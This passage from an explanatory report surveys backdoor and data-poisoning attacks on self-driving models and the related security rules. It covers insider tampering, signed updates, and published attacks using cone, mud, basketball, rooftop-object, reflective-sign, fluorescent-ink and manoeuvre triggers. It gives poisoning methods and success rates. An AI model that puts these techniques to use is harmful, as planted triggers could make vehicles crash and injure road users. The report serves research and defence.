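An engineer who works on a driving model may be able to change its data, training code and weights without breaking into any system. The best-known accusation of insider sabotage at an AI company comes from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In 2024 it sued a former intern for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), alleging a deliberate attack on its systems for training a large language model, according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024).

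TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) gives the company's account. The intern, a doctoral student, allegedly tampered with the code of a training project in June and July 2024 over a grievance about how the company allocated resources. ByteDance dismissed the intern in August. It said the tampering had disrupted a research project but had not affected its official projects or other business. According to Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million*, the company also denied rumours of much larger losses, involving millions of dollars and thousands of graphics processors. Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project* reports that it demanded a public apology as well as damages.

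These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and they describe disruption rather than a backdoor. Engineers look for the cause when sabotage makes training runs fail, but a backdoor would give them no such warning. If ByteDance's account is right, a junior employee was able to interfere with training code in two successive months, and someone planting a backdoor might have gone undetected for longer.

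Reese and colleagues list several cases in which insiders allegedly stole AI secrets. In one case from 2019, former Tesla engineers were accused of taking Autopilot source code to a Chinese employer. Copying code is different from altering it, but an employee may be able to do either with the same account.

Companies can make tampering harder by limiting each employee's access, logging changes and requiring a second person to approve them. Reese and colleagues also point to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI models in temporary computing environments, so any change an insider makes disappears at the next refresh. This suits servers that run a finished model, but training has to save its results, and a refreshed server would reload a poisoned dataset or tampered weights.

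An outsider who breaks into the training servers can do much of what an insider can. Many companies rent these servers from providers that have many other customers. Researchers at the security company Wiz found flaws in the AI platforms of SAP and Hugging Face that let them reach other customers' private material. Reese and colleagues warn that flaws like these could allow an attacker to modify models. Wiz reported the SAP flaws so that the company could fix them, and nobody has shown that an attacker used them to plant a backdoor. A carmaker that runs its own servers avoids the risk from other customers but still has to keep intruders out.

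### Changes to the finished weights

Someone could also replace the model's weights after training, either during delivery to the car or once they are inside it. Replacing them during delivery could affect a whole fleet, but requires control of the manufacturer's update system. A thief, a dishonest workshop or the owner could replace them inside the car, but would need access to its computer and would usually affect only that vehicle.

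Signed updates are the main defence. Before release, the manufacturer uses a secret key to compute a digital signature from the update file. The car checks the signature with a matching public key and rejects the file if even one weight has changed since signing. Many computers run a similar check each time they start, which protects against changes made in the vehicle. An attacker therefore has to steal the signing key or find a flaw in the checking software.

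A signature only proves that the file is the one the manufacturer signed. If the backdoor entered through a poisoned dataset months earlier, the manufacturer signs it with the rest of the file, and every car accepts it. Something similar happened with ordinary software in 2020, when intruders at the US company SolarWinds hid malicious code in a product before the company signed the update, and thousands of customers installed it.

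### In-house training, bought-in models and openpilot

Which routes matter most depends on how a company gets its driving model. Tesla collects the data, labels it and trains the model itself, so it has little need of labelling firms or outside suppliers. The remaining risk comes mainly from its employees, its servers and the data its fleet records. A backdoor that got through would also reach many cars. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Elluswamy put the number of vehicles with Tesla's self-driving software at 1.3 million.

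Tesla tests its driving software in a simulator trained on the same dataset as the driving model. Elluswamy described the simulator as a neural network that generates the video a car would see after each action. Engineers use it to replay old failures with new software and to create rare events, such as a car cutting in. These tests can expose many kinds of bad driving, but the simulated scenes would include an unknown trigger only by chance.

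Like the customer in BadNets, a carmaker that buys its driving model from a supplier can only test the finished weights. It depends on the supplier's choice of labellers, datasets and staff, and may not know what those choices were. Even ordinary code can be hard to examine. Jacobs, in *US bans Chinese software from connected cars, triggering a major industry overhaul*, reports that suppliers treat source code as their own intellectual property, so carmakers are having to vouch for the origin of code they don't fully control.

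Inspecting the source code would not reveal a backdoor in the model's weights. Fernández Llorca and colleagues recommend giving an independent auditor confidential access to the complete model, so that the supplier can keep its secrets from the buyer. A buyer could also demand records of the training data, but it would have to trust the supplier to keep them honestly.

Openpilot, a driver-assistance system from the US company comma.ai, runs on a small device that owners install in their own cars, and the driver has to supervise the system. The company publishes both the program code and the weights of the driving model, so any researcher or attacker can study and test the model that is used on the road.

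Volunteers can propose changes to openpilot's code, and reviewers can read each changed line. When a new driving model arrives, reviewers see only that one large file of numbers has replaced another. The company behind openpilot trains the model largely on recordings that users' devices upload by default. Most of that data is private, so outsiders can't retrain the model from scratch to check it. Owners can also install versions modified by other people, some with different driving models, but they then have to trust whoever made them.

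### Safeguards and the law on learned weights

Signatures protect the weights after training. Data provenance, a record of where each training example came from and who has changed it since, covers the earlier stages. With good records, a developer that discovers a dishonest labeller or a hijacked website can remove everything from that source and retrain. But these records don't help a developer detect a staged street scene, because an accurate record of one looks the same as the record of a genuine scene.

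None of the main rules and standards for vehicle software requires a test for backdoors in learned weights, though they touch on the problem in different ways.

| Rule or standard | Legal force | Routes it bears on | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding in the EU, Japan and other countries that apply it | Suppliers, company servers, the car's computer | Part of the vehicle that the manufacturer must assess, but no specific test |
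| UN Regulation 156 | Binding in the same way | Updates after training | Protected as part of the software |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Voluntary | Suppliers, development, the vehicle in use | No specific method |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Training data and model development | Covered directly, with a focus on errors rather than sabotage |
| US connected-vehicle rule | Binding in the US | Suppliers with Chinese or Russian ties | Not named |

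UN Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to run a security management system and to assess the risks to each type of vehicle, including risks from suppliers. In the EU it has applied to all new vehicles since July 2024. Its annex lists threats that the manufacturer must consider, including staff abusing their access to company servers and attackers altering data or code in the car. The list dates from 2020 and has no separate entry for poisoned training data, so a manufacturer would have to think of including that risk in its assessment.

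UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to protect the authenticity and integrity of software updates. It defines software as digital data as well as instructions, which covers a file of model weights. Of all these rules, it offers the clearest protection for weights. However, it applies to the update process, so it would not stop a backdoor that was already in the model before release.

ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, describes how to do the security engineering that Regulation 155 calls for. A manufacturer identifies what needs protecting and how someone might attack it, rates the risk, and divides responsibilities with its suppliers. These steps could apply to a training archive as easily as to a braking computer, but the standard contains no technique for finding a trigger. Fernández Llorca and colleagues caution that existing vehicle security standards may not carry over to AI.

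ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It covers datasets from specification through collection, labelling and checking to maintenance, and calls for developers to justify their claim that the resulting model is safe. It mainly addresses poorly performing models and gaps in the data. Its data checks might incidentally expose crude poisoning, but a manufacturer would need to combine it with the security standard to address a backdoor.

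The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to guard against data poisoning and tampering with pretrained components, but these requirements do not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval system. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that specific requirements for automated driving have to come through further legislation under the vehicle rules.

The US instead regulates car software according to who made it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on connected vehicles in January 2025. BIS is concerned that China or Russia could compel companies to share data or allow remote access to cars in the US, according to its *Connected Vehicles*. Since 17 March 2026, manufacturers have needed authorisation to sell cars whose connectivity or automated-driving software comes from Chinese or Russian entities, according to DLA Piper's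 *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026). The software restrictions start with model year 2027 and the hardware restrictions with model year 2030.

The BIS rule covers only new sales of vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), so it leaves out heavy self-driving trucks and cars already on the road, which a backdoor could also affect. Its definition of automated driving covers software that operates a vehicle without a driver's input. That wording would exclude the driving model in a Level 2 system, although the rule would still cover the same car's connectivity software.

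It is unclear whether the Commerce Department's rule on connected vehicles covers learned weights. Covington's *Commerce Department Publishes Final Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chain* (2025) says the rule defines covered software as components, including applications and system software, that the main processors run and that directly enable connectivity or automated driving. A driving program can't work without its weights, so a regulator could reasonably treat them as part of an application. But the definition doesn't mention weights or training data. It also excludes open-source software, meaning software whose complete source code people can read and reuse. A model with public weights doesn't fit this exclusion well, because people can't read weights the way they read source code.

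Even if weights do count, the rule depends on their origin rather than their behaviour, so a model that a US company trained on poisoned recordings complies. According to Jacobs, software could also stay in use if a non-Chinese company took ownership of it before the deadline. He gives the example of an Ohio company that acquired code from Quectel, a large Chinese maker of connectivity modules. Honigman's *Navigating New BIS Regulations* describes a related exemption for code that existed before 17 March 2026, if no company with Chinese or Russian ties has modified it since. That exemption would also cover a backdoor already in the software by that date.

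The rule does block one plausible route, in which a government orders a supplier it controls to deliver a tampered model. It also requires carmakers to find out who wrote their software, which would help them trace a backdoor to its source. Starting with model year 2027, carmakers must certify compliance to BIS at least 60 days before the first sale or import if any foreign company has an interest in the software.

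Carmakers have been applying for exceptions. Ford asked to keep importing the Lincoln Nautilus, an SUV it builds in China (AsiaOne, *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses*, 2026). Congress may go further than BIS. Lawmakers from both parties have agreed on a bill that would ban, in phases from January 2027, vehicles and connected technology with links to China and other foreign adversaries (Vimal, *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries*, 2026). The House of Representatives plans to vote on it in the week of 7 December 2026 (Dautermann, *Foley Automotive Update*, 2026). Negotiators have discussed how to define a Chinese vehicle, which matters to Mercedes because it is nearly 20% Chinese-owned.

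## Triggers that fool lane, object and LiDAR detection

An attacker who backdoors a sign classifier only has to choose which wrong label it returns. Lane and object detectors return lines and boxes that mark where lanes, cars and pedestrians are, so the attacker has to decide where the wrong line or box should go. The trigger also has to work from a moving car, whereas the outdoor test in BadNets used a single photograph.

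### Two cones beside a lane

A lane-detection model takes an image from the front camera and returns a series of points along each lane boundary. Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, were the first to give such a model a backdoor with a physical trigger. The trigger was two traffic cones placed close together in the next lane, near the boundary, with one upright and the other on its side. Cones are so common on roads that neither developers nor passengers would find them odd. Han and colleagues found no example of this exact arrangement in widely used traffic datasets, so ordinary roadworks should rarely activate the backdoor.

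The simpler version of the attack involved pasting cones into training photographs and redrawing one lane boundary so that it led into the lane on the left.

The second version hides the mismatch between image and label by exploiting a routine step in training. Software shrinks each photograph to a standard size, and some shrinking functions compute each new pixel from only a few of the old ones. By changing those few pixels, an attacker can make a photograph that looks like an ordinary right-hand bend at full size but shrinks to a left-hand bend with two cones. In symbols, the attacker looks for an image *x*′ that minimises

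‖*x*′ − *x*₀‖ + ‖*S*(*x*′) − *x*₁‖

where *x*₀ is the clean photograph of the right-hand bend, *S* is the shrinking function and *x*₁ is the small picture of the left-hand bend with cones. The first term keeps the change hard to notice, and the second makes the shrunken image match the one the attacker wants. The label still describes a right-hand bend, which is correct for the photograph that a labeller would check.

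The attacker has to know which shrinking function the developer uses. Of the 21 open-source lane detectors Han and colleagues examined, 20 used one of two common functions, so the attacker could prepare poisoned images for both. A developer who inspected the shrunken images would see the cones and the wrong label, but shrinking and training usually run as one automated process.

To measure the effect, Han and colleagues defined a *rotation angle*. Let *P* be the car's current position, *G* its correct destination and *D* the destination that the model predicts. Each destination is the midpoint between the end points of the two boundaries of the lane. The rotation angle is the angle at *P* between the directions to *G* and *D*:

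α = arccos( (*PG* · *PD*) / (|*PG*| |*PD*|) )

The table shows the average angle on 50 test images with the cones for four lane detectors of different designs, trained with wrongly drawn labels. A perfect prediction gives 0°.

| Lane detector | No poisoned images | 20 poisoned images | 100 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 1.2° | 22.3° | 24.6° |
| LaneATT | 0.9° | 24.6° | 25.4° |
| UltraFast | 0.8° | 15.8° | 20.8° |
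| PolyLaneNet | 3.1° | 23.4° | 24.6° |

The 20 poisoned images made up 0.55% of the 3,626-image training set. Poisoning 100 images instead of 20 increased the angle by at most 5°. On 50 images without cones, the backdoored models were about as accurate as the clean ones. The version of the attack with correct-looking labels produced angles of 21° to 35°, using poisoned images made from 100 left-hand and 100 right-hand bends.

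The lane points are positions in a camera image, where perspective squeezes a long stretch of road into a small part of the picture. If Han and colleagues measured the 20° rotation angle in the image, the corresponding change of direction on the road would usually be smaller. But even a few degrees would take a car out of its lane if the error lasted.

Han and colleagues also tested the attack with real cones, in a car park and on an ordinary road. They used a small unmanned ground vehicle and a car running Apollo, the self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. The unmanned vehicle's model mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one, and the vehicle turned left and hit roadside trees. Han and colleagues do not report any collision involving the Apollo car. The collision with the trees shows that a trigger can lead to a crash, but we can't calculate how often it would, because the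 main text gives only example images and a link to videos, with no number of trials for either vehicle.

### Mud, sunlight and a change of viewpoint

*Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2024) tests how much changes in viewpoint, light and weather weaken the cone trigger. It also introduces an alternative, BadLANE, whose trigger looks like mud on the road or the camera lens.

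The BadLANE trigger has no fixed shape. In the poisoned images it consisted of 900 brown pixels scattered inside a randomly placed square, so the model had to learn to respond to enough of the right shades of brown. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also trained networks to generate versions of the trigger with the effects of sunlight, shadow, rain and snow. They poisoned 10% of the training images, which were 1,280 pixels wide, and moved every lane boundary in their labels 60 pixels sideways.

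They measured success as the share of lane points the model put within 20 pixels of the attacker's chosen positions. The table compares the two triggers on LaneATT, one of the detectors Han and colleagues had attacked. Zhang, Liu and colleagues simulated all the changed conditions.

| Condition | Two cones | BadLANE mud |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| Different position | 55.3% | 86.5% |
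| Different viewpoint | 64.1% | 94.4% |
| Different size | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Sunlight | 51.4% | 92.0% |
| Shadow | 52.4% | 94.1% |
| Rain | 78.6% | 93.8% |
| Snow | 60.3% | 92.4% |

A score near 50% probably means that the trigger failed completely, rather than that it worked half the time. On another detector, PolyLaneNet, a plain white square scored between 52.6% and 52.9% in all nine conditions, including the unchanged one, and failed triggers on the other detectors had similar scores. A model that does not respond to the trigger at all therefore seems to score about 53%. By that standard, sunlight and shadow made the cones ineffective as a trigger, and moving the cones made them nearly ineffective.

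The comparison favours mud in that the poisoned images showed the cones in a fixed place but the mud in many places and shapes. In a second experiment, Zhang, Liu and colleagues left out the weather-generating networks. The mud trigger's average success in changed weather and light fell from 93% to 83%, but its success under changed views stayed at about 92%. When they also replaced the shapeless patch with a fixed brown square, success under changed views fell to 71%. Cones might also have worked better in changed conditions if the poisoned images had shown them in more positions and kinds of light.

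Mud scored lower than the cones on PolyLaneNet when the trigger's size changed, at 70% compared with 88%. The results also depended on which error the attacker wanted. When the attacker wanted the lanes to disappear, mud succeeded 91% to 97% of the time and cones 34% to 47%. When the attacker wanted bends to look straight, all the triggers scored within about one percentage point of each other on each detector, even those that had failed elsewhere. Many of the lane points were probably close to a straight line already, so the score for this error is a poor guide to whether a trigger works.

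Zhang, Liu and colleagues then put a backdoored model in control of a small robot on an indoor track. It drove along a straight section at 1 km/h, and they counted a success whenever it left its lane. They used an ordinary camera position, a camera tilted downwards and brighter lighting, with 20 runs in each setting for each of the three scenes:

- With a clean track and lens, the robot left its lane in 4 of 60 runs.
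- With stickers of mud on the track, each about the size of a sheet of A4 paper, it did so in 55 of 60.
- With dirt on up to a tenth of the lens, it did so in 49 of 60.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues report trial counts for these runs, which the main text of the cone study does not. However, they do not report the same runs with an honestly trained model, which might also have failed with a dirty lens. The robot also moved at a small fraction of a car's speed, so the model received many more images of each sticker.

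A trigger that works in many forms is harder to keep secret. Ten mud patterns that had not appeared in training also activated the backdoor, so real mud might too, for example while a manufacturer was testing its cars on farm roads. The two-cone trigger is less likely to appear by accident because it requires an unusual arrangement, but that also makes it easier to disable.

*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes DBALD, an attack designed to make poisoned images look natural. It first calculates which parts of a road scene most influence the lane detector's error, then uses an image generator to paint a patch of mud or a cone there and blend it into the scene. Unlike the cone attack, DBALD requires the attacker to know what type of detector the victim will use. In one dataset, a program for spotting generated images flagged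 59% of the BadLANE images and 3% of the DBALD images.

Liao and colleagues poisoned 10% of the images in each of two sets of photographs. Depending on the detector, average success was between 81% and 95% on motorway scenes, and between 67% and 77% on city scenes, which had pedestrians, junctions and more clutter. Mud was about 5 to 7 percentage points less successful in night photographs on the four detectors. Cones did better than mud at night on all four, probably because they are easier to see in the dark.

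Liao and colleagues also took 100 photographs of real cones on four closed roads, by day and night. The attack scored 57%. When they used software to add rain, blur or obstructions, it scored between 45% and 49%. They describe these drops as slight and the attack as robust, but they do not report how a clean model scored on the same photographs. In their main test on city scenes, the weakest triggers scored 47% with the same attack and detector. If that is close to the score of a failed trigger, the real cones had only a modest effect, and no measurable effect in simulated rain.

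### A picture of a basketball and a real one

An object detector draws a box around each car, pedestrian or other object in an image and labels it. The usual backdoor makes the detector mislabel or miss one object near the trigger. *Detector Collapse* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes backdoors that disrupt detection across the whole image, wherever the trigger appears. One version, Sponge, makes the detector fill the image with false boxes, and the other, Blinding, makes it treat everything as background.

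The attacker needs more access here than in the lane attacks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls the whole training process. They added the trigger to 10% of the training data and changed the loss function, but not the labels, so that the detector learned to perform badly on images with the trigger.

The detectors' scores are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. A YOLOv5 detector trained without a backdoor scored 35.3 on a large collection of everyday photographs and 32.6 when the photographs contained the trigger. The Sponge detector scored 34.5 without the trigger and 2.1 with it, and the Blinding detector scored 34.1 and 8.5.

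Sponge also slows the detector, because later software has to sort through all the false boxes. On a fast graphics card, the time to process one image rose from 5 to 114 milliseconds. A camera running at 30 frames a second delivers a new image every 33 milliseconds, so a car with this detector would have to skip frames or fall behind.

To test triggers in a real scene, Zhang, Hu and colleagues filmed printed patterns and a real basketball from five ranges of angle between 15° and 165° and at five distances between 1 and 5 metres, recording 100 frames at each position. A printed picture of a basketball activated the backdoor in 95% of frames when seen from straight ahead, but in only 14% and 15% at the two most oblique angles. It worked in 90% of frames at the second-nearest distance but in none at the farthest. The other printed patterns, including a chessboard and a cartoon cat, became less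 effective in much the same way.

The real basketball was more reliable than the flat picture. It worked in 92% of frames from straight ahead, 58% and 60% at the most oblique angles, and 41% at the farthest distance. A ball looks round from every side, while a flat picture of one looks like a thin ellipse from an angle.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also changed the poisoned images for the test with the real ball, so the ball's shape may not be the only reason for the improvement. They used an image generator to paint many slightly different basketballs into the images, whereas each printed pattern had appeared in training in a single form. As with mud, this variety may account for much of the trigger's reliability.

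At 50 km/h, a car covers 5 metres in about a third of a second, so it would usually pass a trigger that works only at that range before it could make a wrong manoeuvre. An attacker could use a larger object, since a ball 1.2 metres across looks as big at 25 metres as a basketball does at 5. But a ball that size beside the road would attract attention, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues didn't test one.

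### How a laser scanner detects a car

A LiDAR scanner sends out a short laser pulse, and a sensor next to the laser records when the reflection returns. If the round trip takes time *t*, the distance to the object is *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. The reflection from a car 30 metres away returns after about 200 billionths of a second.

The scanner sends pulses in many directions to build a *point cloud*, a set of points in three-dimensional space. Each point also has an intensity, which records how much light came back. A learned detector then looks for groups of points that resemble a car and draws a three-dimensional box around each, with a position, size and direction.

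A physical trigger produces fewer LiDAR points at longer distances because the beams spread out. If neighbouring beams are half a degree apart, the gap between them is about 4 centimetres at 5 metres and 26 centimetres at 30 metres. A ball 80 centimetres across would then produce about 260 points at the shorter distance and about 7 at the longer one. The trigger also has to change the shape of the point cloud or the intensity of the points, so an attacker cannot assume that a pattern painted on a car will affect a LiDAR detector as it would a camera-based one.

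### Objects on the roof and a reflective sign

*Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, SenSys 2022) presented the first backdoor attack on LiDAR object detection. When an attacker puts an ordinary object on a car's roof, a self-driving car with the backdoored detector fails to detect that car and might drive into the back of it. The paper suggests insurance fraud as a possible motive.

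To poison the data, the researchers added the points of a ball or bag to the roofs of cars in recorded point clouds and deleted the boxes around those cars. They chose the place on the roof by training their own detector and finding where the object most changed the detector's internal representation of the car. With a ball 80 centimetres across, the attack succeeded 92% of the time at the chosen place and 74% at a random one. Smaller balls worked less well, and one 40 centimetres across had a success rate of 71%. These results came from a public driving dataset with 14% of the training frames poisoned. With 2% poisoned, the success rate was still above 50%.

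A person checking the data might notice a car without a box. In a less conspicuous version, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues left the boxes on all the real cars and put the trigger on fake cars they had added without boxes. These fakes were clusters of points that didn't look like cars but had a similar effect on the detector. When the researchers asked 50 people to mark the vehicles in a sample of poisoned frames, only 13.5% of the responses identified the fakes.

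They then mounted a LiDAR on a real car and drove it towards a black Honda saloon, from 30 metres away to 5 metres, approaching from behind and from both sides. They ran the backdoored detectors on the recorded frames:

| Object on the roof | Frames | Missed, basic version | Missed, version with fake cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo bag | 187 | 96% | 94% |
| Cargo bag, 10 cm out of place | 427 | 92% | 89% |
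| Cargo bag, target car moving | 256 | 95% | 93% |
| Exercise ball | 130 | 97% | 89% |
| Exercise ball, another car passing | 177 | 92% | 90% |
| Cardboard box instead of the bag | 194 | 76% | 68% |
| Suitcase instead of the bag | 191 | 76% | 65% |

The first five rows are strong results, measured at distances where a car could still brake or swerve. However, frames from a single drive resemble each other, so 187 frames provide much less evidence than 187 separate encounters would. In the last two rows, a detector trained to respond to a cargo bag also missed most cars carrying a suitcase. Many ordinary cars carry luggage on the roof, so one of them could expose the backdoor long before the attacker used it.

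In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) tried to make a smaller trigger work by choosing a material that reflects laser light well. A smooth metal surface behaves like a mirror, sending a strong reflection back to the scanner only when the laser hits it nearly head-on. A rough, pale surface scatters light in many directions, so some returns to the scanner from almost any angle.

They gave each material a score,

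score = 0.2 × mirror-like reflection + 0.8 × scattered reflection

with both terms averaged over angles from 0° to 80° at a laser wavelength common in cars. Titanium dioxide, the white pigment in many paints, came first with 0.26. Aluminium scored 0.21, copper 0.20 and paper 0.17. The trigger was a metal plate about 20 by 30 centimetres coated with the pigment and disguised as a "Baby on Board" sign in the rear window. Few laser pulses return from glass, so a cluster of bright points there stands out in the point cloud.

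For the poisoned data, Chaturvedi and colleagues calculated the average brightness of such a plate over all angles. They also put fewer points on it at greater distances, as a real scanner would. They poisoned 15% of the training frames and then tested the real sign in about 500 pairs of LiDAR and camera recordings.

In most of these tests, the attacker tried to make the detector draw boxes that were too small, and the success rate measures how much the boxes shrank. The rate was between 90% and 94% on three detectors that used only LiDAR. The SenSys attack scored between 34% and 43% in the same tests, but Chaturvedi and colleagues had replaced its large rooftop object with their small sign, so these scores do not contradict its earlier results.

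In tests with signs of different materials, the score picked the best material but did not predict the order of the rest. Titanium dioxide reached 96% on a detector that also used a camera, and copper reached 78%. Aluminium, which the score had ranked second, did worst at 37%, below plain white paper at 46%. Careful modelling of brightness mattered less than one might expect, since giving the trigger's points random intensities in the poisoned data still produced 92%.

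Viewing angle made little difference, with success between 89% and 96% from the left, behind and right. Success was 100% at close and long range but 80% at medium range. There is no physical reason to expect a dip at medium range, so there may have been too few samples at each distance to give precise rates. When Chaturvedi and colleagues generated the digital trigger without adjusting its points for distance, success at medium range fell to 30%.

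The attacker had to poison a fairly large share of the training data. On one of the LiDAR-only detectors, the attack succeeded 70% of the time when 5% of the training frames were poisoned and 94% of the time at 15%. Success also depended on the attacker's goal. Attempts to make a car disappear completely succeeded 95% of the time on that detector but 58% of the time on the one that also used a camera.

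### Ink that glows only when someone lights it

Stickers, cones and rooftop bags stay visible once an attacker places them, so someone may remove them before the target arrives, or an investigator may find them afterwards. *FRBAT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) addresses this by using fluorescent ink on traffic signs. The ink is transparent in ordinary light and glows bright green under an ultraviolet lamp. The backdoored classifier classifies the sign correctly until someone turns the lamp on.

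Wu and colleagues added green, irregular four-sided patches to 5% of the training images and gave them all the same wrong label. On collections of German, Belgian and Chinese signs, the attack succeeded on 95% to nearly 100% of digitally altered test images, across four kinds of network. At a poisoning rate of 1%, it worked on 91% of the German signs but only 9% of the Belgian ones. The German collection is much larger, so 1% of it is many more images. Here too, the number of poisoned images may matter more than their share of the training data.

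The outdoor tests used a real sign on a tripod on a closed road. In daylight, the attack worked 90% to 100% of the time at 1 and 2 metres. At 3 and 4 metres, the pattern was no longer clearly visible, and Wu and colleagues recorded no result. At night, the attack worked at least 90% of the time up to 3 metres and between 50% and 100% of the time at 4 metres, depending on the angle. They attribute the difference to the lamp's beam, which spreads and becomes too weak to make the ink stand out against daylight.

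These limits make the attack much harder to carry out on a road than an invisible trigger might suggest. Someone has to stand near the sign with a lamp and switch it on as the target car approaches, and a passer-by could see the person and the green glow. A car would also have to read the sign from much farther away than 4 metres to stop in time. The ink does help the attacker, because it could stay on a sign for weeks without anyone noticing it or any car misreading the sign.

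### Results compared

The success rates below are not directly comparable because some measure lane points moved, some measure frames in which a detector missed a car, and others measure how much a bounding box shrank. None of these experiments used a driving simulator. The only vehicles reported to have left their lane under a backdoored model's control were the small unmanned vehicle and the indoor robot.

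| Work | Task | Trigger | Poisoning rate | Success | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Lanes | Two cones | 0.55% | Predicted direction turned by 16–25° | Images; also an Apollo car and a small unmanned vehicle, with no trial counts in the main text |
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues | Lanes | Mud | 10% | 83–95% on average in images; 104 of 120 robot runs | Images with simulated weather; small indoor robot |
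| Liao and colleagues | Lanes | Natural-looking mud or cone | 10% | 67–95% on average in altered images; 57% with real cones | Images, including photographs from closed roads |
| Zhang, Hu and colleagues | Objects | Real basketball | 10% | 75–76% of frames on average | Images filmed at 1–5 metres |
| Zhang, Zhu and colleagues | Cars, by LiDAR | Bag or ball on the roof | 14% | 89–97% of frames | LiDAR frames recorded from a moving car |
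| Chaturvedi and colleagues | Cars, by LiDAR | Reflective sign in the rear window | 15% | 90–94%, measured by box shrinkage | LiDAR and camera recordings of a real car |
| Wu and colleagues | Traffic signs | Fluorescent ink under ultraviolet light | 5% | 95–100% in altered images; 90–100% outdoors by day, up to 2 metres | Images; real sign on a tripod |

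## Triggers that act on planning, control and vision-language models

Planning and control software works with the positions and speeds of other road users, so an attacker can use a movement as the trigger. The attacker drives a particular manoeuvre near the target car and leaves nothing on the road to find. Physical triggers such as stickers or cargo bags have to fool a camera or laser scanner before they can affect the car's driving. Unlike a backdoored sign classifier, which returns a wrong label, a backdoored planner or controller makes the car steer or brake, and this changes what the car measures next.

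### Predicting where other cars will go

Before a car plans its own path, it predicts the paths of the vehicles around it. In *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors*, Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2023) poisoned a prediction model trained on nuScenes, a public dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore. They altered training examples so that one vehicle made the trigger movement and another vehicle's recorded future was a sudden stop. A car using this model might react to braking that never happens.

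Some of the triggers worked badly. When the trigger was a car at a fixed distance ahead or behind, ordinary traffic often produced the trigger without the planted outcome. With 30% of the scenes poisoned, the model's average error on clean recordings rose from 3.5 to 3.9 metres. Using a car braking at a random position as the trigger raised the clean error to more than 5 metres.

Two cars moving in step made a much better trigger. Poisoning 10% of the scenes changed the error on clean scenes by no more than 5 centimetres. A single car braking at a particular position worked about as well and is easier for an attacker to arrange. That car could even be behind the vehicle whose path the model mispredicted, where its braking should make little difference.

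These attacks label training examples with a false future path, which a careful check might catch. Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023), in *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, instead disguised their poisoned examples as natural-looking drives with labels that appear correct. Their trigger is the recent path of the nearest vehicle, which makes the model predict a false future path for that vehicle, such as a turn towards the self-driving car.

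### Two cars passing at once

A wrong prediction matters only if the planner responds to it dangerously. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, attacked the driving decision directly. Their agents learn by offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed set of recorded drives with a reward attached to each moment. In 10% of the data, they added a trigger, replaced the car's action with a sudden left turn or braking, and changed the reward so the agent would learn to repeat that action.

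The attack used three triggers. In the first, two cars pass the target at the same time, one on each side. In the second, one car passes while another overtakes and pulls in front. In the third, a car ahead on the left brakes suddenly while another overtakes.

Chen and colleagues describe these manoeuvres in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen and when. The operator F means "at some moment in this period", and G means "throughout this period". For cars A and B passing the target together, the description is

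F[*t*₁, *t*₂] (A is in *R*₁) ∧ F[*t*₁, *t*₂] (B is in *R*₂)

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are small squares of road in the lanes on either side of the target, *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the start and end of the period, and ∧ means "and". Software then gives each simulated manoeuvre a score, which is positive if the manoeuvre fits the description. The usual scoring method takes the best moment for F, the worst moment for G, and the lower of the two scores for "and". If car A gets 0.4 metres inside its square but car B never comes within 3 metres of its own, the score is −3. The researchers vary the cars' speeds and starting positions at random until the score is positive, so they don't have to draw each path by hand.

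An agent trained only on these examples also turned left when a single car passed, because its input is nearly the same whether one car passes or two. Chen and colleagues therefore added an equal number of near misses, examples of similar manoeuvres in which the target car keeps driving correctly. Without the near misses, the agent failed to reach its destination in every run with a manoeuvre that only resembled the simultaneous pass. With them, it failed in 0% of those runs on easy roads, 9% on medium ones and 11% on hard ones.

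Near misses that resemble the trigger too closely can also make the backdoor less reliable. The researchers normally used manoeuvres that scored −15 or lower. Raising the limit to −10 reduced failures in response to the real trigger from 100% to 91% on easy roads.

The table shows how often five backdoored agents failed to reach their destination, first without the trigger and then with it. Each figure is an average over 100 simulated drives.

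| Agent | Easy roads | Medium roads | Hard roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC, which copies the recorded driver | 33% → 90% | 45% → 71% | 35% → 31% |
| BC-safe, which copies only the safer drives | 35% → 92% | 48% → 73% | 36% → 71% |
| BCQ | 0% → 69% | 28% → 83% | 37% → 78% |
| CDT | 15% → 73% | 32% → 69% | 34% → 65% |
| COptiDICE | 0% → 100% | 15% → 100% | 33% → 100% |

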